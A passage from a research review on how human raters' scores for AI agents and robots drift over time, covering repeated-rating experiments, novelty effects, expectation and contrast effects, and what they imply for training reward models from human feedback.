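where q is the item's quality and D is the average drift over all positions. Suppose scores rise by 0.1 with each of ten stories, so the first gets no bonus and the last gets 0.9. The average bonus D is 0.45. Stories of quality 6 and 7 will average 6.45 and 7.45, and the gap between them is still one point. But both scores are too high, and an editor who accepted everything above 6.4 would wrongly accept the weaker story.

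The protection comes from averaging over many raters, each with a separate random order. A single reader may see the weaker story last and the stronger one first, which would make their ratings almost equal, at 6.9 and 7. With 100 readers, random differences in order leave an error of only about 0.03 points in each story's average.

Some kinds of drift affect comparisons even when items are shown in random order. If raters gradually use less of the scale, the average gap between good and bad items shrinks, although their ranking stays the same. With yes-or-no labels, a shift in the raters' threshold changes the labels of borderline items but not clear ones, so the approval rate can change even when the quality of the items does not.

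Random order within each week also can't make scores from different weeks comparable. If raters score one version of an agent in January and the next in February, D may differ between the months, and the difference will look like a change in the agent. Mixing recordings of both versions into one random sequence gives them the same D. The scores will still depend on the mix, because many poor early attempts can make a borderline new one look better than it would among attempts of similar quality.

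## Experiments in which people score the same agent behaviour again

Few researchers have asked people to score recordings of a learning agent a second time. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment, which used a robot arm and 90 online workers.

### One hundred robot clips, scored twice

The robot had only partly learned to move its gripper to a green button and press it, so it made mistakes. Yu and colleagues recorded six attempts, three successful and three failed, and cut them into 100 three-second clips that each showed one movement. Every worker scored the 100 clips in order and then, without being told, the same 100 again. Half the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The task took about half an hour, so each clip came back after roughly 15 minutes.

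The workers probably didn't recognise the repeats, since three robotics specialists who tried the task beforehand didn't notice them. The table shows how often workers gave a clip the same answer both times, averaged over the 45 people in each group. The last column gives the agreement expected if every answer were picked at random, with each option equally likely.

| Type of answer | Self-agreement | Random answers |
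|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Workers repeated only a quarter of their scores exactly, so few can have been reusing numbers they remembered. When scores within two points of each other counted as matching, they were as consistent as the good-or-bad labels. This tolerance doesn't give scores an unfair advantage, though it is wide for this scale, because random scores would still match less often than random labels.

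Low agreement could come from random inconsistency, so Yu and colleagues also compared each worker's average for the two sets of 100 clips. They counted a shift if the average score changed by more than 0.5 or the share of clips labelled good changed by more than five percentage points. By this measure, 74 of the 90 workers shifted.

| | Average rose | Little change | Average fell | Statistically significant change |
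|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad (45 workers) | 23 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 to 10 (45 workers) | 25 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 26 | 42 |

Random inconsistency would have produced far fewer shifts. A worker with 76% self-agreement changed about 24 labels. If each change was equally likely to go either way, only about a dozen of the 45 workers would have passed the five-point threshold, but 33 did. For scores from 0 to 10, the agreement figures suggest that the difference between a worker's two scores for a clip had a standard deviation of two to three points. Chance would then move the average over 100 clips by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and at most a handful of workers would have shifted by more than half a point, but 41 did. These estimates assume that one answer doesn't affect the next. A worker whose attention lapsed for twenty clips could shift further by accident, but such lapses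 are unlikely to explain a shift in nearly everyone.

The evidence that scores tended to rise is weaker than the evidence that they shifted. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 48 to 26 would occur about 1.5% of the time. Most of this evidence comes from the good-or-bad labels. Among workers who gave scores, the split was 25 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 21% of the time. Yu and colleagues don't report the average size of the shift, so a developer can't use the results to work out a correction.

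### Why the averages may have risen

Simple habituation is a poor explanation for the rise. Habituation moves scores towards neutral, so it would raise the average noticeably only if workers' scores had started well below neutral. But most workers used high and low scores in fairly balanced proportions.

The existing data could provide a better test, because Yu and colleagues had a separate measure of quality. During training, they rewarded the robot for moving towards the button and penalised it for moving away. If workers habituated, the gap between their scores for these two kinds of movement should have shrunk in the second half. If they became more lenient, both scores should have risen.

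Yu and colleagues suggest that workers expected the robot to do well because the task was easy. The instructions included a video of a person doing the task, which may have encouraged this expectation. Workers may therefore have started with a human standard and relaxed it after watching the robot struggle, as adaptation-level theory predicts. But practice could also have made rating feel easier, as in the short-story experiment, or the movements may have become more likeable as they became familiar. None of these explains why 26 workers became harsher. Some of them may have grown bored, or decided that the robot was worse than they had first thought.

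A control group would have helped separate these explanations, because every worker saw the repeated clips after the same practice. Suppose the clips average 5.0 at first and 5.6 when the same workers see them again. A control group could score 100 different clips of similar quality, then score the original clips for the first time. If the original clips also averaged 5.6 in this group, the rise would come from practice or a changed standard. If they averaged 5.0, the rise would depend on having seen those particular clips before. Another group could score the original clips twice with an unrelated task in between, to test whether a break reverses the change.

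The experiment was also short and repeated each clip only once. Yu and colleagues chose a single repeat so that workers wouldn't notice, and they acknowledge that they can learn little from it about longer-term change.

### Other checks of self-consistency

Raters can be more consistent than these workers were. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues, 2021), people scored four-second clips of a simulated robot moving through a room with people in it. Four raters each scored 200 clips twice. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 when raters judged only whether the robot disturbed people, and from 0.71 to 0.76 when they also judged how efficiently it moved. For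 comparison, the good-or-bad labels in the button experiment would have a kappa of about 0.53 if workers used both labels equally often.

The navigation raters had written guidelines, could replay each clip, and had a description for every 20 points on the scale, from "unacceptable" at 0 to "perfect" at 100. Any of these may have helped them score consistently. But high agreement doesn't rule out drift. A rater who added three points to every score the second time would still have a high kappa, and Bachiller and colleagues did not report whether second scores were higher or lower.

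Some consistency checks could also remove raters whose answers have a reasonable explanation. In *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020), four people judged an automated car that either changed lanes or stayed in its lane. The researchers counted a person as inconsistent if they gave the same feedback to both actions in the same traffic situation. Three people were consistent in 89%, 86.7% and 78.7% of trials. The fourth was consistent in only 44%, and the researchers discarded that person's data. Random answers would be consistent about 50% of the time, so carelessness is a plausible explanation. However, someone who had come to dislike the car's driving overall would also fail this test, because they would reject both actions.

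### Live feedback on a learning agent

When people score an agent while it learns, no moment repeats exactly, so researchers have to look for similar moments. *Pref-GUIDE* does this with data from 50 people who watched agents play three video games and gave continuous feedback on a scale from −1 to 1. They watched five minutes of bowling, ten minutes of a treasure hunt and ten minutes of hide-and-seek.

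The researchers used a neural network to turn each short stretch of play into a list of numbers, then plotted the stretches so that similar ones were close together. Consistent raters would have given neighbouring stretches similar scores. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, neighbouring stretches often had very different scores, though this was less clear in bowling. For one participant, the researchers chose eight stretches from each game and paired each with its closest match at least 100 time steps away. Some pairs looked almost identical but had very different scores.

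The plots are coloured by score and don't show when people gave each score. The time between two similar stretches would help to separate drift from random inconsistency. If the scores have independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the rater's leaning changes from d(t₁) to d(t₂), then

average squared difference = 2σ² + (d(t₂) − d(t₁))²

Suppose σ is 0.3. Without drift, the average squared difference is 0.18, whether the stretches are one minute apart or eight. If the rater becomes 0.4 points harsher over eight minutes, the average squared difference rises to 0.34 for stretches eight minutes apart. Averaging the later score minus the earlier one over many pairs would also show the direction of the change.

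Even a clear trend would not prove that the rater's standard had changed, because two moments that look alike can deserve different scores. In a treasure hunt, an agent that enters an empty room for the second time is wasting time, so a person would be right to score that visit lower than the first, even though the pictures may match. The same problem affects less direct evidence from *Pref-GUIDE*, which found that agents learned better from comparisons of scores given within five seconds of each other than from comparisons across the session.

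### Robots after the novelty wears off

None of these experiments followed people long enough to test what robotics researchers call the novelty effect. *On the Novelty Effect in Human-Robot Interaction with Catharina Vesterager Smedegaard* (Nash, 2019) describes the usual view that people behave differently around a robot while it is new and return to their old habits once it stops being exciting. If excitement raises ratings, they should start high and then fall.

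Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, gave 12 people eight one-hour sessions with a home robot over five weeks. In weeks 1, 2 and 5, the robot approached them repeatedly, and they pressed a button when it was as close as they wanted. The average distance was 565 mm in week 1, 570 mm in week 2 and 514 mm in week 5. People let the robot come about five centimetres closer, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance. A change in how they used a rating scale can't explain the result, because they pressed a button instead of choosing a number.

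Koay and colleagues also concluded that some early preferences faded as people got used to the robot. In week 1, 33 people let it come about three centimetres closer when it approached from the front side than from straight ahead. The 12 who continued showed no significant difference between the two directions over the whole study. But a three-centimetre difference could easily fail to reach significance in a group of 12 even if nobody's preference had changed, so this is weak evidence of habituation.

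Later studies used rating scales and often found only small changes. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015), 58 students talked three times within about an hour to either a very humanlike robot or a machine-like one. Eeriness ratings fell from 3.25 after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third, on a five-point scale. The second and third conversations were mock job interviews in which the robot was either encouraging or rude. Between the two interviews, likeability rose from 3.86 to 3.97 for the encouraging robots and from 2.93 to 3.20 for the rude ones. The robot's behaviour therefore affected likeability much more than the repeated interview did.

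The direction of change over longer periods varies:

- In *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), likeability ratings over eight weeks fell from 4.51 to 4.33 for the robot Pepper and from 4.22 to 4.02 for an on-screen character. Neither change was statistically significant.
- In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a small group of blind people used a navigation robot for three weeks. They came to agree significantly more strongly that they preferred the robot to ask others to move or help, instead of asking themselves.
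- In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), most ratings of people's relationship with a robot did not change significantly between two sessions. One measure rose by less than 5%.

Ratings of some qualities also settle faster than ratings of others. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their ratings of its competence settled fastest, while their ratings of how threatening it seemed fluctuated most. First-session scores may therefore predict later ratings better for competence than for threat.

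In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave the first robot they saw an average score of 3.86 and the second 3.35. Their cuteness ratings suggest that they were comparing the two robots, so fading novelty may not fully explain the drop. A robot designed to be cute scored 3.71 for cuteness when people saw it first and 4.29 when they saw it second, while an ordinary robot scored 3.14 when seen first and 2.43 when seen second. The difference between the robots was therefore 0.57 in people's first ratings and 1.86 in their second, as expected if people judged the second robot against the first.

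People can rate a tool as more useful once they are familiar with it. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) followed 12 scientists who each used an AI system ten times over three weeks to write openings for social media threads about science. After an average of about four sessions, users understood the system well enough to anticipate its output, and from then on they rated it 12.1% more useful. Most of the increase came from the option to edit the system's instructions. The higher ratings may therefore be accurate, because users had learned to get better results.

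Another problem with studies in public places is that different people may answer at different times. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most such research combines data from different users, and that little of it follows the same people over repeated encounters. Suppose ten visitors rate a café robot, five giving it 8 and five giving it 4. If only the five who gave it 8 return, and they give the same score again, the average rises from 6 to 8 although nobody has changed their mind.

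Ratings can also disagree with behaviour. In *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect*, a supermarket robot recommended wine, but the people who used it did not intend to buy any. Their behaviour suggested a very different evaluation from their survey answers, and the researchers suspected a novelty effect.

People's responses to a robot can change even when their ratings stay the same. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021) reports that people's involvement with a robot did not change significantly over three game sessions, but their game scores did. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested robots designed on the assumption that people will always respond to the same action in the same way. The robots influenced people as intended over a handful of interactions but failed later, as people adapted to them. People's behaviour may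 be steadier when they teach a robot. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to teach a robot to recognise household objects over five sessions, and the effort participants put into teaching did not change significantly.

### A month of conversations with a chatbot

The clearest evidence of drift over weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked about 2,000 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same language model, having altered its internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. Each version's setting stayed fixed throughout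 the study. After every conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points in total. A developer who chose a warm version because of its first ratings would get little more than a third of the expected advantage by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, when warmth appeals most.

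Random assignment provides a comparison that the button experiment lacked. If practice with the rating scale or tiredness with the study had shifted everyone's scores equally, the 11-point difference would have remained. Kirk and colleagues attribute the decline for warm versions to habituation. Adaptation-level theory also fits, because warm conversations would raise people's standard and cool ones would lower it. The groups could also have converged because people gradually used a narrower range of scores. If everyone had rated the same new, moderately warm chatbot at the end, lower scores from people used to warm conversations would have pointed to a changed standard.

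Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cool versions, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasure of the conversations without changing their view of how useful the conversations were. But the initial difference in helpfulness was too small to shrink much.

The experiment also suggests that judgements of helpfulness can change. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy. Helpfulness ratings for personal conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy conversations, or about five points over the month. People may have become harder to please, or the advice may have become repetitive.

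*Tailored to you* (2026), another study of repeated chatbot use, found instead that people rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. Because this happened in every experimental condition, it could reflect growing skill with chatbots or a general change in how people answered the questions.

How much people use a chatbot also changes over time, so developers who measure use instead of ratings may not avoid drift. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), people's use of a nutrition chatbot declined over seven weeks in every group. The type of agent may also matter. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) found that over two weeks the share of actively engaged responses rose when a robot led the exercises and fell when a chatbot did.

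People can also become more attached to talking with a chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished, and compared the trend in these answers with the trend in how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot. Liking rose over the month for about 59% of people and fell for the other 41%. More than half of those whose liking fell, or 23% of all participants, became sadder to stop. If these people kept coming back, a developer who relied on usage figures would miss the fall in their ratings.

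## Experiments on what the rater expects of the agent

In a long rating session, raters gain practice, get tired and watch the agent change, so it is hard to tell whether a score fell because they came to expect more. Researchers can test this more cleanly by giving people different expectations and then asking them all to score the same action.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with online workers who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route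 that avoided them.

After every step, the person scored the dog on a slider from −50 to +50. The slider's labels included a mild electric shock and scolding on the negative side, "Do Nothing" at 0, and praise and treats on the positive side. Each person watched three walks that the researchers had programmed in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. In the first two walks, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The table shows the scores for the first step of that third walk.

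| First two walks | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when it followed bad walks and punish it when it followed better ones. The means for the bad and alright groups differ by 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. The bad group's mean is far below its median, which implies that some people in that group still punished the dog.

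Fatigue could explain the earlier observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns, but it can't explain these results, because all three groups had scored two short walks before the critical step. A tired person might leave the slider at 0, but would have no reason to switch from reward to punishment. Familiarity with the route isn't enough to explain the negative scores either. The alright group had already seen the route twice, but the good group had just watched the dog change its route and also gave negative scores.

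MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people score an action by how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

feedback = value of the action − average value of the agent's current behaviour

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 8. The alright route should then earn +4 after bad walks, 0 after alright ones and −2 after good ones. The ratings after bad and good walks fit this pattern, but people who had seen two alright walks gave −18.3 rather than about 0. They may have expected the dog to improve with training and punished it for making no progress. The difference between the alright and good groups wasn't statistically significant, so the data don't show whether people mind a lack of progress more than a decline.

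The participants were trying to teach the dog, and it makes sense to reward an imperfect step when the dog had been doing worse before. Their opinion of the route may therefore have stayed the same while their scores changed. MacGlashan and colleagues consider such feedback useful and designed an algorithm, COACH, to learn from it. But a reward model that treats scores as a measure of quality would learn different values for the same step.

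### Ratings after a better or worse agent

Expectations also affect ratings when people only judge a recording. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 online workers for six experiments with Atari video games. Each person watched two clips of a computer agent playing a game and rated each from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Excellent"). Some people saw a beginner and others an expert, followed by an agent of middling skill. A control group saw the middling agent first, and the researchers used their ratings of it for comparison.

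In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the middling agent higher after seeing a beginner and lower after seeing an expert. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen person who saw the beginner would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three, counting ties as half. The effect of seeing an expert was slightly smaller.

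The control group was rating for the first time and the other groups for the second. Practice could therefore have affected the comparison, but it would have shifted the other groups' ratings in the same direction whether they had first rated a beginner or an expert. The results fit a learned expectation, but adaptation-level and range-frequency theory also predict them.

When people could see the game score in Pong, an objective measure of performance, they still rated the middling agent higher after seeing a beginner. The effect of seeing an expert first was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

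Contrast was also less clear for an agent late in its training. In Pong, it appeared when the second clip showed an agent 40% or 60% of the way through training, but at 80% the differences narrowly missed significance. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that people could hardly tell this agent from the expert. That would explain why seeing an expert first made little difference, but not why seeing a beginner first had no clear effect either. Perhaps a nearly expert agent already scores close to 5, so its rating has little room to rise.

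Random assignment is important in these experiments because people score the same behaviour differently from the start. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score the same robot's attempts at Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. Everyone scored the same attempts from 1 to 10. Nine people based their scores mainly on how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven on how many rules its cards satisfied, and 20 on both. Replacing some raters halfway through a project could therefore change the scores in a way that looks like drift.

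### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Direct comparisons between two behaviours cancel out a general increase in strictness, but not a change in the rater's beliefs about the agent, which can favour one behaviour over the other. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who trusts the car may prefer the short road, while one who has seen it swerve may prefer the long one, even if both recordings show a safe journey.

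Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters judge an action by what they imagine the agent would do next. In a simple example, a safe option is worth 0, and a risky option leads to a second choice that either wins 10 points or loses 10. If the rater thinks the agent will make the wrong second choice with probability p, then

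value of the risky option = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

A rater who believes p is 0.3 values the risky option at +4 and prefers it. If the rater sees the agent make some mistakes and revises p to 0.6, the value falls to −2 and the preference reverses. The rater still wants the agent to win, and the two options haven't changed.

To test whether beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally. In each pair, one video showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it badly, and the other showed slower, safer driving.

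People who had seen the crash preferred the safer driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash leaned further towards safety was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, so the experiment doesn't show how much a single crash changes an ordinary rater's judgement. The analysis covered only 138 people, mainly because many failed the attention checks, and it used only the answers they were extremely confident in.

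Taking the agent's ability into account can lead to better training. Dandekar and colleagues trained simulated agents to cross a grid with cliffs, using computed preferences in place of human ones. When an agent made a random move half the time, preferences that allowed for this led to an average return of −7.36. Preferences that assumed perfect control led to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But when an agent made random moves only 10% of the time, the accurate assumption did worse, with a return of 1.47 compared with 3.11 for assuming perfect control.

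This creates a problem for developers who reuse old comparisons. A rater may be right to prefer cautious driving in January, while the car is clumsy, and faster driving in March, once it has improved. A reward model trained on both sets of labels without dates would treat the change as inconsistency.

An agent's appearance might also affect how much people demand of it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, 14 people gave feedback on recorded attempts by a robot with either a cute or a plainer face. They gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, and the plainer robot 1.71. Some people encouraged the robots, and one remarked that a robot was "trying his best". But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.061, one-sided), and the study was too small to settle the question.

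### Beliefs about how the environment works

A rater can also be wrong about the world the agent acts in. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly university students. Participants gave feedback on planned routes for a cartoon elf, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Each participant saw either grassy or icy maps. The researchers then told each one either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes.

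Participants gave feedback in three ways. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from its successes or falls. For each kind of feedback, the researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or to those for stable ground.

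The people who read that the ground was stable favoured riskier routes, by about one standard deviation. Everyone had the same goal, so the difference came from what they had read about the ground. This effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer can't assume that replacing comparisons with corrections would solve the problem.

Shaheen and colleagues also asked people how likely the elf was to slip, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came through this belief. This belief accounted for 0.59 of the 1.07 standard deviation difference on the grassy maps, and 0.33 of the 0.99 standard deviation difference on the icy maps. Some of the remainder could come from people choosing the routes they thought the researchers wanted. The estimates for belief are less certain than the estimate of the overall effect, because the researchers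 assigned the instructions at random but not the beliefs. Cautious people may both expect more slips and prefer longer routes, although the analysis adjusted for earlier measures of belief and behaviour.

Participants' feedback also drifted slightly. On the icy maps, it was 0.17 standard deviations less cautious in the third task than in the first, although participants had learned nothing new about the ground. The order of the tasks was random, so differences between the tasks are unlikely to explain this. Feedback on the grassy maps did not change significantly.

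Outside such an experiment, raters learn from what they see, so a later score may differ because the rater knows more. Real changes in belief are probably smaller than those in the experiment, where people were told that the ground was either completely safe or extremely slippery.

### Crowd labels and computed labels

People's judgements can also become less useful late in training without any change in what they expect. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Some agents learned from human comparisons, with 50 people judging each pair of clips and the majority deciding the label. Others learned from labels that a program produced by applying a formula for good performance to each clip.

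The agents received ten rounds of labels, the last after 190,000 steps of training, and then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. The researchers measured performance with the formula. In the table, a score of 1 means that an agent did as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Labels | Up to 190,000 steps | After 190,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.61 |
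| Standing | Computed | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walking | Crowd | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walking | Computed | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Running | Crowd | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Running | Computed | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of labels worked about equally well until the last round. After that, the agents trained on crowd labels fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the agents once most of the clips looked close to the target behaviour.

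This explanation doesn't require the raters' standard to shift. Suppose two late clips have qualities of 6.9 and 7.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, and a majority of 50 people would be right only about 64% of the time, whereas the computed label is always right. If an early pair has qualities of 2 and 5, a single person is right 95% of the time.

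However, the raters agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the choices had become harder, agreement should have fallen. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that the task may instead have become easier, because later pairs more often included one clearly better clip. For standing, where the gap in performance was largest, the crowd's labels matched the computed ones slightly more often in the later rounds.

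People may have shared an idea of how an agent should stand that differed from the formula. The crowd-trained agents would then score badly even if people liked how they stood, because the same formula was used to produce the computed labels and to measure success. Alternatively, the reward models may have contained errors that mattered more once labelling had stopped. The gap opened during the final 310,000 steps, when the agents could drift towards behaviour that the reward model overrated, with no rater to correct it.

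Rising expectations are unlikely to be the main cause, because participants made comparisons instead of giving scores. The average participant also answered only 138 of about 6,000 questions, which means few could have followed the agents from beginning to end. A stronger test would give the early and late pairs to new raters in a mixed order. If the new raters also did worse on the late pairs, earlier exposure could not be the reason.

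Agents trained on crowd labels did better at the start than agents trained on computed labels. After the first round, when both kinds of labels covered the same clips, the crowd-trained agents scored 0.66 for standing and 0.87 for walking, compared with 0.54 and 0.69 for the others. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call a pair of clips a tie. Every computed label favored one clip, even when neither looked much like standing or walking.

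### Why trainers give less feedback

When people can choose whether to give feedback, the amount they give can drift as well as the scores. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) reports this in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Its agent, also called Cobot, suggested topics of conversation, introduced users to each other and started word games. Over five months the agent took 63,123 such actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished it 3,171 times, about once for every 20 actions.

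Cobot learned to favour the actions that its most dedicated trainers preferred, but its average reward fell. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because some users got used to Cobot's behaviour or bored with it, and because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

The average reward can fall even as users become happier. Suppose users at first respond to 10% of an agent's actions with an average score of +0.5, and silence counts as 0. The average reward per action is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If they later respond to only 4% of actions, with an average score of +0.8, the average reward drops to 0.032. The developer can't tell from the average whether the silent users are satisfied, bored or gone.

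A drop in praise can also undo what an agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot and an algorithm called TAMER, which predicts the feedback a trainer would give to each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it moved forward. Because one reward was less than the robot had received before, TAMER lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for moving.

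Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested what affects how often people give feedback. Students pressed one key to reward and another to punish a TAMER agent learning to play Tetris. In the first experiment, some students knew they were teaching the agent, while others believed they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. This is weak evidence against the idea that people rate differently when they think they are teaching, because the researchers did not compare the scores the two groups gave to the same move.

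In the second experiment, one group's agent always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. Another group's agent chose worse moves when its trainer gave feedback less often. A third group's agent made poor moves on a schedule copied from a trainer in the second group, so its mistakes did not depend on its own trainer's feedback. If trainers fall silent because the agent is doing well, mistakes should prompt them to give feedback again, and mistakes made in response to their silence should prompt the most feedback.

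Across all the students, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Among those who had trained their agent to play reasonably well, the ten whose agent responded to silence gave feedback somewhat more often than the 16 whose agent always played its best (p < 0.1). This only slightly supports the idea that satisfaction causes the silence, and fatigue could still be part of the reason. Deliberate mistakes also did not help the agents learn. In the full sample, the agents that always played their best ended up clearing more lines of blocks than those in either other group.

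## Records of rating work over days and months

The experiments on expectation were short, and the researchers decided what people saw before each rating. Paid rating work can last for months, and the agent, the raters and the mix of items may all change. This makes drift harder to isolate, but researchers can still detect it when a person judges the same item twice, when a project records the order of the judgements, or when several people judge the same material.

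### The same item judged again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session contained 60 choices, and people could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the left-right positions of the patients to make the repeats harder to recognise.

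The analysis covers the 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, so each judged every repeated pair between six and ten times. For each pair, the researchers counted how often a person chose the patient they didn't usually choose. On average this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Tossing a coin for every answer would give about 35%. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were evenly balanced.

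These percentages combine answers from the same session with answers from different days, so they don't show drift on their own. To look for change over time, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Each model estimated how much weight the person gave to each of the eight facts. They then used each person's session models to predict the same 10,000 random choices and measured how much the predictions agreed.

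Agreement between session models fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Sixty choices are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so any two session models will disagree somewhat, but this error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions. The decline therefore points to a real but small change in how people chose. The time between sessions accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

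Even so, it matters that direct comparisons changed at all, because a general increase in strictness would apply to both options and cancel out. The kidney choices could still change if people altered how much weight they gave each fact.

The researchers also divided people by how stable their answers and their session models were. The 147 who were stable on both measures came to rely more heavily on the facts they considered most important. They may have been saving effort, or they may have made up their minds. We can't tell which from the choices alone, or whether a developer should treat the change as an error. The 153 who were unstable on both measures kept shifting the weight they gave to different facts. For this group, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total shift in weights. But this measure adds up all changes since the first session,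 so it can never go down, and even random choices would produce a strong correlation.

A better test is whether a model trained on one session gets worse at predicting later ones. In the least stable group, errors became more common as people answered more questions after the training session. This trend was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session and narrowly missed significance for the second (p = 0.06). The increase was smaller for everyone else. The overall error rate was also 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Inconsistency alone would explain that gap, but not the rise in errors over time.

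### Identical exchanges with different scores

Large contradictions in ratings are easier to find than trends. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person had scored the same chatbot greeting, a reply to "Hello", as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

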